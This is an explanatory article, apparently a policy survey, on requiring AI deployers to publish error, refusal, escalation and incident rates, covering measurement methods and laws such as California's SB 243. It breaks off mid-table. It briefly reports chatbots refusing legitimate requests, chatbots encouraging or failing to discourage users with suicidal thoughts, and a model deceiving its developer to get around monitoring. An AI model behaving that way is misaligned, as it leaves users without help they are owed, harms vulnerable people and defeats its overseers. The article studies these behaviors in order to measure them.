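# Mandatory public statistics on deployed AI behavior, and whether disclosure changes conduct

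## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

The proposal would require companies that run AI systems for the public to publish, at fixed intervals and in a common format, how often those systems make mistakes, decline requests, refer people to a human and cause harm. This is an example of what lawyers call mandated disclosure, a legal duty to publish specified information rather than to behave in a specified way. A company with a very bad record would comply by publishing it accurately. Supporters expect publication to improve the record anyway, because customers, journalists or the company's own managers will react to the numbers. The main dispute is whether they do react, and whether the company then improves the system or only makes the numbers look better.

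### What a company would publish

The duty would fall on the deployer, meaning the company or body that runs an AI system for users, whether or not it built the underlying model. For example, an electricity supplier that rents a language model from an AI developer to run a customer-service chatbot on its website is the deployer. Suppose that over one quarter the chatbot holds 400,000 conversations, in which customers make 600,000 separate requests.

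The error rate is the number of wrong outputs or decisions divided by all outputs or decisions of the same kind. The supplier's staff can't check every answer, so they compare a random sample of 2,000 answers about tariffs with the actual terms. If 60 are wrong, the error rate on tariff answers is 3 percent. The refusal rate is the share of requests the system declines. If the chatbot declines 24,000 of the 600,000 requests, the rate is 4 percent. That figure includes both justified refusals, such as declining to give a man his neighbor's account details, and mistaken ones, such as declining to tell a woman how to reset a tripped fuse.

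The escalation rate is the share of interactions that the system hands to a human or refers to an outside service such as a crisis line. If it escalates 60,000 of 400,000 conversations, the rate is 15 percent. An incident is an event in which the system's behavior caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. For example, a customer might lose power after following the chatbot's wrong advice about a payment plan. To tell whether six incidents in a quarter is a lot, one needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for an incident to occur. Six incidents in 400,000 conversations is a rate of 1.5 per 100,000.

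The error, refusal and escalation rates make sense only when read together. A supplier could cut its chatbot's error rate by having it decline every hard question about tariffs, but the refusal rate would rise. A high escalation rate could mean that the chatbot is cautious or that it is useless.

Companies and researchers already publish a good deal about AI systems, but most of it does not record how the systems behave in deployment. A benchmark, for example, measures a model's performance on a fixed set of test questions, usually before release. The supplier's customers ask their own questions, such as a half-explained one about a tariff that changed last week. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposes public registers where anyone could compare competing systems on standardized measures. The registers would make systems comparable, but the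 scores would come from set assessments rather than records of real use.

Model documentation, such as the "model card" that a developer releases with a model, describes the model's intended uses and how well it performs at them. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that such documents often contain built-in assumptions about use, and so reveal little about what people actually do with the system. Some developers voluntarily disclose more, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades them on this, with indicators for usage data and post-release monitoring.

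Incident reports to a regulator do cover real use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for collecting them on AI and cites as one example the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA gathers confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. Confidentiality makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents passengers from using the reports to compare airlines. The reports alone also can't be used to calculate an incident rate, which requires a total such as the number of flights. A notice that a user is talking to an AI is also a mandated disclosure, but it doesn't help the user judge whether the answers are good.

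### Where the proposal came from

In a June 2023 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that generative AI companies must publish transparency reports. They began with questions nobody outside the companies could answer, such as how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves and how often the answers were wrong. They modeled the proposed reports on those that social media companies issue on harmful content. For each category of harmful output, a company would define the category, explain how it detects cases, and state how often users encountered them during the reporting period. It would also have to describe its safeguards and how it enforces its terms of service, and analyze whether both work.

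They thought the cost was manageable because a statistic requires only a small sample of conversations. Software could flag the ones about medicine, and a medical expert would then judge whether the chatbot's advice was wrong. They argued that human review has to stay because a company that could detect every harmful output automatically could block it and would have nothing to report. They wanted reports first from general-purpose chatbots and from systems in high-risk settings such as medicine, finance, law and hiring. They expected companies to resist over expense, reputation, legal exposure and trade secrets, and concluded that policymakers should require companies to publish if they would not do so voluntarily. In *Introducing RDR's Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, Ranking Digital Rights makes a similar but narrower request for numerical reports of how often a company enforces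 its usage policies.

Nicholas took up the idea in August 2024 but shifted the emphasis to summary statistics on how people use AI systems in high-risk areas such as health care and education. One of his examples shows why a refusal rate might matter. After researchers found that chatbots gave wrong information about voting, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without data on how many people were asking such questions, Nicholas wrote, no one could tell whether the policy mostly prevented misinformation or mostly kept voters from learning things. Yet he thought transparency reports were better suited to describing users' questions than AI answers, because answers vary so much with the wording of the query and the user's settings. That variation is a problem for any published error rate. He did not call for a mandate, only for lawmakers to "encourage"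 such reports. He worried that companies would turn the reports into marketing if they could freely choose the contents. Among the companies that had signed up to government transparency commitments, he could find a report only from Microsoft, and he judged it to be largely marketing.

The proposal became legislative text on January 21, 2026, when three advocacy groups released the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for states to adopt. More than 70 organizations endorsed it, according to the Consumer Federation of America, one of the three groups. Under the bill, the state attorney general or another suitable body writes rules that describe the risks of harm to users and set metrics for them. Every month, each chatbot provider must assess its chatbot against those metrics and post information on its website. It must also reduce the risks as the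 rules require. The bill defines a provider as anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot", which would cover both the electricity supplier and the developer it rents from.

EPIC (2026), another of the three groups, announced that Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar had sponsored a federal version in July 2026. The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Federal Trade Commission choose the metrics and keeps the monthly assessment, but requires publication only quarterly. It lists the risks to assess as "covered harm, emotional dependence, or compulsive usage". It exempts software that gives only contextualized replies and cannot respond outside a narrow purpose. An electricity company's chatbot might therefore be exempt if it can discuss only electricity, but would be covered if it also wrote poems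 on request.

Neither text lists error, refusal or escalation rates. Both let a regulator choose the figures, so a legislature could pass either one without deciding what companies would have to count. By 2026 the general idea was common enough that Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, gave "transparency reporting" its own category, which covers reporting to an attorney general or on a public website.

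### From a published number to better conduct

Publication can improve the supplier's chatbot only if four things happen in order. Someone must measure the chatbot's behavior accurately. The supplier must publish the figure in a form that allows comparison. Someone whose opinion matters to the supplier must notice and react. The supplier must then respond by improving the chatbot rather than by gaming, which means improving a published figure without improving the conduct behind it.

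Suppose the supplier reports 3 percent errors on tariff questions and its main rival reports 1 percent. A newspaper prints the comparison, some customers leave, and the board wants to know why. The supplier could improve next quarter's figure by connecting the chatbot to its current price list or, more cheaply, by telling its reviewers to count half-right answers as right.

Each step depends on the one before, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each step had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 24 percent of the time. Nicholas says disclosure works through brand damage and the threat of regulation. He concedes that scholars of transparency often find this mechanism inadequate, because disclosures are aimed at no particular reader or go to watchdog groups that lack the money to use them. He answers that legislators were already writing AI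 laws, so usage data would reach readers with power. In that version, disclosure changes conduct by leading to better-informed laws, and customers don't need to read the data.

### Why supporters want a mandate

A well-known result in economics, called unraveling, suggests that mandatory disclosure should be unnecessary. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, traces the result to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

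Suppose five electricity suppliers have chatbots with error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. Each supplier knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. Customers know these five rates but not which supplier has which, so they assume that any supplier that doesn't publish has the average rate, 3 percent. The best supplier therefore gains by publishing its 1 percent. The remaining four now average 3.5 percent, so the supplier with 2 percent publishes too. That raises the average of the silent suppliers to 4 percent, so the supplier with 3 percent publishes, which raises it to 4.5 percent, so the supplier with 4 percent publishes. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 5 percent.

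The case for a mandate rests on the ways voluntary disclosure can fail, and Dranove and Jin list many. The simplest is cost. Suppose that publishing costs each supplier as much as it would gain from looking 1.2 percentage points better. The first two suppliers still publish, since they gain 2 and 1.5 points. The third would gain only 1 point, so it doesn't publish, and customers can no longer tell the supplier with 3 percent errors from the one with 5. But Dranove and Jin also cite the economist Boyan Jovanovic's result that where cost is the only reason for not publishing, forcing everyone to publish costs society more than it is worth.

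Unraveling also requires customers to notice when a company doesn't disclose something and to assume the worst. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have not usually shown diners their hygiene reports until a law made them. Hardly anyone choosing an electricity supplier will notice that it hasn't published its chatbot's error rate. But these customers may well overlook the rate even if it is published, and then the mandate works only if somebody else reads it.

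The result also assumes that quality has a single, well-defined scale, which AI deployers lack. If one supplier counts only the errors that customers complain about and another checks a random sample, a 1 percent error rate from the first may be worse than a 3 percent rate from the second. A careful company cannot prove it is better by publishing a number that nobody can compare with other companies' numbers. This seems to be the strongest argument for a mandate, which would help at least as much by setting a common definition as by forcing companies to publish.

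Sometimes no company in an industry will disclose a harm their products share. Cigarette makers all kept quiet about long-term harm, even those whose products were less harmful, because the information would have discouraged smoking in general. Chatbot companies may have a similar reason not to be the first to publish a count of incidents.

A mandate can also backfire. A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look, and Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all. The People-First bills address this problem by requiring the monthly assessment as well as its publication. They have no equally direct remedy for another danger described in the review, that companies will put their effort into whatever the figures cover and cut back on everything else.

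### The general case against disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is the broadest attack on mandatory disclosure. It reviews the evidence on loan terms, medical consent forms, contracts and much else, and concludes that disclosure regularly fails because lawmakers, disclosers and readers must all do difficult things well. People mostly don't read what is disclosed to them. When one software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its license agreement, it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone claimed the money. Lawmakers like disclosure because it is easy to pass, so it can crowd out rules that would work better. A later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), stresses that even a well-designed form competes with all the others people receive. American home buyers, for example, get at least 50 at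 a mortgage closing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information can help, and cite the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows.

Much of this evidence concerns documents given to people who must make an unfamiliar decision on the spot. Quarterly chatbot statistics would go largely to reporters, regulators and corporate buyers, some of whom work with statistics professionally. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that such intermediaries do their work without mandated disclosure. Restaurant critics can, because they can judge the food by eating it. A reviewer can put test questions to a supplier's chatbot, but cannot find out how many real customers got wrong answers, because the conversations are private and the supplier holds the records.

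Eric Orts, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, answered them in *Defending Disclosure* with cases he thought they had ignored, including fuel-economy labels, greenhouse gas reporting and company accounts. He also suggested that having to produce a figure can prompt a review inside the firm. A supplier's head of customer service, for example, might learn that 3 percent of tariff answers are wrong and act on it before any outsider sees the number. But Orts does not measure the effects of the cases he names, and he grants that nobody can simply assume a disclosure rule will improve a market.

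## Turning AI behavior into comparable rates

Within one company, even a crude error count is useful if staff count the same way every quarter. Comparing companies is harder, since two deployers can publish honest figures that differ threefold when they count different events, divide by different totals or have different customers. Epidemiologists and pollsters have dealt with most of these problems for decades. AI adds others, because a chatbot can partly answer a question and its behavior can change overnight.

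### Defining the event

Someone must first decide what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on whether harm must occur. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes events in which an AI system nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that caused harm, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does the same. California's law on the most advanced models also covers some events that have not yet caused harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

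Suppose the electricity supplier's chatbot tells a customer that her payment plan is in place when it isn't, and a human agent notices before anyone cuts off her power. That is an incident by the database's definition, but probably not by the OECD's. If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 300 customers before anyone fixes it, there is also the question of whether to count one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. An engineer looking for causes could reasonably count one, but a rate calculation has to include all 300, because the chatbot could have answered correctly in each conversation.

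Raters can disagree even when a behavior is carefully defined. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists who rated the chatbot's replies to people in serious distress agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. It is easier to judge whether a tariff answer matches the price list, so error rates on tariffs should be more comparable across companies than error rates on emotional support.

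### Choosing the denominator

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the choice of denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars mostly avoid the problem because crashes can be divided by miles driven. Nearly all large American employers use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, so hiring software lacks a comparable denominator.

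Santoro's hardest case is medicine, where a harm rate could have at least three denominators: the number of outputs the AI produces, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, or patient encounters in which an AI system is active. At a hypothetical hospital, 12 patients come to harm in a year in cases that involve AI. The hospital's software produces 3 million outputs, clinicians respond to 60,000 recommendations, and AI is active in 20,000 encounters. The rate is 0.4 per 100,000 outputs, 20 per 100,000 decisions, or 60 per 100,000 encounters. A vendor would presumably prefer to publish the rate per output because it is the lowest.

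The candidate denominators also differ in how easily a hospital can count them. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, and current record systems can't trace which of them contributed to an injury. Encounters are easy to count, but the total lumps trivial uses of AI with decisive ones. Decisions come closest to the moment when AI affects care, and better logging would make them countable. But even a perfectly measured rate of harm per AI-assisted decision would not show that the AI caused the harm. That requires a comparison with similar patients treated without it. Santoro also wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a low overall rate of harm can hide a high rate in one group.

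The rate of a chatbot behavior can be calculated per claim, message, conversation or user, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an AI grader checked the facts in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. In the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the model o3 does very slightly better per claim, with 12.7 percent of its claims wrong against 12.9 percent for the older GPT-4o. But 22.0 percent of o3's responses contained at least one major error, against 20.6 percent of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is that o3 made about nine claims per response and GPT-4o about eight, so o3 had more chances to make an error. The two measures also count different errors, since the figure for claims includes minor ones.

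In its report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI also estimated two rates: 0.15 percent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A newspaper could correctly print either one as "the rate", but a company that published the figure for messages would look three times better than one that published the figure for users. Messages are also a poor unit for spotting this risk because, as OpenAI has noted elsewhere, the signs can be spread across a conversation that otherwise looks ordinary.

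### Separating harm from use and reporting

Incident databases usually have no denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If the supplier's incident count rises from six in one quarter to twelve in the next, the chatbot may have become twice as dangerous, it may have held twice as many conversations, or the supplier may have added a button for reporting problems.

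Their remedy starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe. For the supplier, the question might be "Among customer conversations that concern a payment plan, how many per quarter contain advice that leads to a disconnection?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, and sorts the result by whether harm and exposure are each growing.

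| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Use rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Use falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth label, Unclassifiable, covers cases where the evidence can't establish one of the trends. The label "Mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still grows if use rises faster than harm per use falls.

That is what Mengesha and colleagues think happened with chatbots and self-harm. They asked how many conversations a year involved American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. The AI Incident Database was little help, with two matching entries for 2024, representing two people, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of this increase, by a factor of thousands, came from two entries that summarized many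 cases at once, one of them about a statistic OpenAI had published on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

So they built estimates from OpenAI's percentages, published user numbers and market shares. Conversations in which people sought such support (the exposure) rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, a factor of 3. Those with a bad response (the harm) rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. Harm per conversation therefore fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. They classed the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. A simulation that allowed for errors in all four estimates gave Mitigating a weight of 59 percent, Unclassifiable 32 percent and Escalating 10 percent.

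The totals are less reliable than the trend. They assume that chatbots responded badly in 60 percent of these conversations in 2024, a share taken from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations. OpenAI chose those examples because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The true number of bad responses could be far below 4 million. But a bias that is the same in both years cancels out of the trend, and OpenAI separately estimated that bad responses on this subject fell 65 percent in real traffic after its 2025 updates. The estimates also assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, because the analysts had no comparable figures for them.

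Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers: direct measurement, combinations of indirect sources, expert guesses, and abstention. Their chatbot estimates are in the second tier. If every large deployer had to publish how many such conversations it handled and what share went badly, those estimates would be replaced by direct measurements.

### Drawing the sample

User complaints are a poor basis for estimating how often a problem occurs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year to estimate the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, since many people who see such content never report it and some were looking for it.

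The alternative is to check a random sample from the logs. If the supplier's reviewers check 2,000 tariff answers and find 60 wrong, the estimated error rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.3 to 3.7 percent. If they check only 200 and find 6 wrong, the estimate is still 3 percent, but the interval widens to about 0.6 to 5.4 percent. A table that printed "3%" for both would hide how much less precise the second estimate is.

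For rarer problems, simple random sampling wastes most of the reviewers' time on harmless material. Pinterest therefore uses a risk score from its safety software to sample suspicious items more often, then gives each of them less weight in the total to compensate. The supplier could do the same with conversations about payment plans, sampling them at ten times the rate of others and counting each one a tenth as much. Its reviewers would see many more dangerous cases without inflating the rate. This works only if every conversation has some known chance of selection. If the supplier drops conversations that customers abandoned halfway, which may well be the worst ones, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

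Pinterest could afford daily figures because a language model does the labeling. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and produces results about 15 times faster. A quarterly mandate on thousands of deployers would probably lead many of them to use language models for labeling too, which raises the question of how to handle the models' labeling errors.

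### Correcting an imperfect labeler

Suppose an AI labeler flags 3 percent of the supplier's answers as wrong. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is 80 percent. Its specificity, the share of right answers that it doesn't flag, is 98 percent. The true error rate is then about 1.3 percent, which is below 3 percent even though the labeler misses a fifth of the errors. Out of 100,000 answers, about 1,280 are wrong, and the labeler flags about 1,025 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 98,720 right answers, or about 1,975, so about two-thirds of its 3,000 flags are mistaken.

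The general relation is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the supplier, the formula gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.78. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

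Correcting the rate requires knowing the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, and when errors are rare the result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 97.5 percent instead of 98, the same 3 percent flag rate would mean a true error rate of 0.6 percent. At 98.5 percent, it would mean 1.9 percent. To estimate specificity to within half a percentage point, the supplier's staff would have to check about 3,000 correct answers by hand. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this human-checked set and the main sample.

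It's not clear that the supplier should use the AI labeler. If its staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen answers and counted the errors, they would know the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. Using the same amount of checking to correct this labeler leaves a margin of at least 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected AI judge does better than human checking alone, and the method is poorly suited to a mediocre labeler looking for rare errors.

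The problem gets worse as the event gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of views go to violating content and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, about half of all its flags are false. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and corrects it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. That rule is sensible for internal use, but a public comparison could put one deployer's corrected rate beside another's uncorrected one, so a mandate would have to specify which to use.

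Comparisons between deployers can come out wrong if a regulator, to save money, tests a labeler once and has every deployer use the same sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler (2026) demonstrates the problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions, and summarized each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. In his most severe case, correcting both models' results with shared values made the less accurate model appear more accurate, with high statistical confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before using shared values. In his simulations, another estimator that uses human labels for each model performed better than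 the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Calibrations also go out of date. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, used human labels from August 2021 to estimate how common toxic comments were on three social media sites in each week of 2022. They show that any such projection assumes something has stayed the same. The formula above assumes that sensitivity and specificity have, while a common alternative assumes that a given labeler score still corresponds to the same probability of a true case. If the labeler's scores shift between quarters, the formula tends to overstate the change and the alternative tends to understate it. A wrong assumption causes less error when the labeler is more accurate, but the safest course for a quarterly figure is to collect fresh human labels every quarter.

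Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 agreed with human checkers on 75 percent of factual claims. The company reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people.

### Adjusting for easy and hard cases

A deployer's error rate also depends on its case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases it handles. Suppose two deployers each hold a million conversations, but deployer A mostly answers questions about opening hours while deployer B handles many disputed bills.

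| | Deployer A | Deployer B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations | 900,000, with 1% errors | 500,000, with 0.8% errors |
| Hard conversations | 100,000, with 10% errors | 500,000, with 8% errors |
| Observed errors | 19,000 | 44,000 |
| Raw error rate | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Expected errors | about 16,690 | about 46,310 |
| Observed ÷ expected | about 1.14 | about 0.95 |
| Adjusted error rate | about 3.6% | about 3.0% |

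B has a lower error rate than A in both easy and hard conversations, yet its raw error rate is more than twice A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A customer with a disputed bill who chose A for its lower raw error rate would get the worse chatbot.

Case-mix adjustment compares the two deployers as if they had handled similar mixes of easy and hard conversations. Pooling both deployers' records gives an error rate of about 0.93 percent for easy conversations and 8.33 percent for hard ones. At those rates, A would have made about 16,690 errors on its own mix of conversations. It made 19,000, or 1.14 times as many. The same calculation for B shows that it made 0.95 times as many errors as expected. Multiplying each ratio by the overall pooled error rate of 3.15 percent gives adjusted rates of about 3.6 percent for A and 3.0 percent for B, so B performs better after adjustment.

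The calculation uses each deployer's own mix of conversations, so adjusted rates can still mislead slightly when mixes differ a lot. An alternative is to apply each deployer's error rates to a common mix. With the pooled data's mix of 70 percent easy and 30 percent hard conversations, A's adjusted rate is 3.7 percent and B's is 3.0 percent. But if a deployer handles only a few hard conversations, its error rate on them is too unreliable to use.

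Neither method corrects for differences that nobody recorded. If A's hard conversations are mild complaints and B's are threats of legal action, but both are labeled "hard", B still looks worse than it should. The adjustment also counts a wrong opening time and a wrong disconnection date as one error each, and it ignores customers the deployer turned away before a conversation began. Surgeons and hospitals have argued for decades over what to include in the equivalent adjustment for death rates.

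Adjusting for too much can also excuse a deployer for problems that its own chatbot created. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is a reason to adjust for length. But some conversations are long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the customer, and a formula that expects more errors in long conversations would excuse those errors too. Sorting cases by what the customer asked at the start seems better, though even that fails when the danger emerges only later.

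### Stating how little is known about rare incidents

Serious incidents may be so rare that a sample contains none, so a count of zero may only mean that the sample was small. By an approximation called the rule of three, if nobody finds an incident in n randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If each case has a probability p of being an incident, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so any higher rate would have made a sample with no incidents unlikely.

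Suppose the supplier's reviewers read 2,000 conversations and find no incident. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000, or 600 incidents across the quarter's 400,000 conversations. That upper limit assumes the reviewers would recognize an incident, which is doubtful if the harm happened later, at the customer's home.

A small deployer with 3,000 conversations and no incidents can rule out only rates above about 100 per 100,000, while the supplier's known rate is 1.5. A ranking by incident rate would put the small company first on almost no evidence. One fix is to publish an upper limit next to the estimate, as *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) does for rule-breaking content on social media. The supplier's six incidents are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.3 per 100,000, so a drop to three incidents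 next quarter could easily be luck.

### Refusals, partial answers and updates

The supplier's chatbot declined 24,000 of 600,000 requests, a refusal rate of 4 percent. Suppose it should have declined 15,000 of the 600,000, for example because they asked for someone else's account details. It could have declined 12,000 of those 15,000 along with 12,000 legitimate requests, or only 3,000 of the 15,000 along with 21,000 legitimate requests. The refusal rate is 4 percent in both cases, but in the second the chatbot leaks far more private data and frustrates far more customers.

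A useful report would therefore give two rates. The first is the share of requests deserving refusal that the chatbot refused, which is 80 percent in the good case and 20 percent in the bad one. The second is the share of legitimate requests that it refused, which is about 2.1 percent in the good case and 3.6 percent in the bad one. To calculate these rates, reviewers have to sample answered requests as well as refused ones, since some of the answered ones deserved a refusal. AI developers already make this distinction in their own tests. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra treats handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones as separate goals, and Anthropic reports over-refusal separately for Opus 5. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, where standing instructions include safety guidance, than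 when outside software used it without such instructions. So a developer's test results can't replace a deployer's figures, even when the model is the same.

Declining to answer also changes the error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a set of short factual questions. One declined to give a specific answer 52 percent of the time and was wrong 26 percent of the time. The other declined 1 percent of the time and was wrong 75 percent of the time. Among the questions each model tried to answer, the error rates are 54 and 76 percent, a much smaller gap. A rule therefore has to state whether the denominator includes refusals.

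Many responses are neither answers nor refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which help as far as safety allows instead of complying fully or declining. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered requests in Anthropic's own apps that Fable 5's safeguards flagged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how testers struggled to score these substitutions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI got 93 percent accuracy when it counted the substitute's answers and 56 percent when it counted every refusal as a failure.

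The frequency of these interventions was just as hard to pin down. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. One independent tester found that they affected about 8 percent of its tasks, and another found about 35 percent. These figures don't contradict each other, because the denominators and the case mix were different. It would make sense for a mandated report to count full answers, partial answers, answers from a substitute model and outright refusals separately, though reviewers would still disagree about what counts as a partial answer.

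The system may also change during a quarter. By August, when Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, it had revised the safeguards, and the substitute was the newer Opus 5. Suppose the supplier's chatbot makes 5 percent errors in January and February and 1 percent in March, after an update. With equal traffic each month, the quarterly figure is 3.7 percent, which describes neither version. The average can also completely hide a terrible week followed by a quick repair. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their method. Deployers could report each version separately, but each figure would then rest on fewer conversations and have a wider margin of error.

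Measurement methods also change. OpenAI warns that its future figures on sensitive conversations may not be directly comparable with past ones, because it keeps refining its definitions and tools. A regulator can't sensibly forbid such refinements, since early definitions are often bad. It could require a deployer that changes its method to label one quarter's sample with both the old and new methods and publish both results, so that readers can tell how much of the change in the figure came from the new method.

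## Figures that laws already require on chatbots, hiring tools and insurers' decisions

Several American states now require chatbot companies to report a figure on how their systems behave, usually the number of times in a year that the chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, such as the 988 suicide hotline. This gives the numerator of an escalation rate but not the denominator. New York City requires employers to report the rates at which hiring software selects people of different sexes and races, and the federal government requires health insurers to report how often they refuse to approve care. The insurers' figures are the most complete of these, but they were first published only in March 2026.

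### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service, so an electricity supplier that uses one would have nothing to report. The operator, meaning the company that makes a companion chatbot available, must have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. Starting on July 1, 2027, it must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The office posts the data online.

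The report may contain "only the information listed", which means the referral count and a description of the company's procedures. A company that wanted readers to be able to work out a rate would have to publish its number of users somewhere else.

Earlier versions of the bill would have required more. The January 2025 draft, reproduced in the bill tracker of the news organization CalMatters (2025), would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users under 18, how often those users went on to attempt suicide, how often they died by it, and how often a chatbot brought the subject up. Amendments in March removed the attempts and deaths, which a chatbot company would seldom learn about, and extended the count of detections to users of all ages. The bill had also required regular third-party audits from the start, and amendments in July added that the auditor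 must be independent and that companies must publish a summary of the results.

On September 4, six days before the Assembly voted, amendments replaced the audits, the summaries and both remaining counts with the referral count, and moved the start of reporting to 2027. According to an Assembly analysis, the bill had lost some of its support because of the latest changes. The Senate's final analysis, dated a week after the amendments, still included a letter from the California State Association of Psychiatrists that praised the bill for making companies report suicidal ideation detected among minors, although the amended bill no longer required this.

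Losing the count of detections may matter less than it seems, because a chatbot that works as the law intends gives a referral whenever it detects suicidal thoughts, so the counts of detections and referrals should be close. Having both would mainly have exposed chatbots that detected suicidal thoughts but gave no referral. The count of times a chatbot raised the subject of suicide was probably the greater loss, because it was the only figure left in the bill that might have revealed a chatbot causing harm. Harmful cases would still have had to be separated from appropriate ones, since asking a distressed person directly about suicide is often good practice.

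The law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require them to publish what they find.

### What a referral count can mean

Suppose three companion apps each report 18,000 referrals, and each user who needs one gets exactly one.

| | Users | Share who express suicidal thoughts | Share of those the app detects | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
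| App A | 1 million | 2% | 90% | 18,000 |
| App B | 3 million | 2% | 30% | 18,000 |
| App C | 1 million | 6% | 30% | 18,000 |

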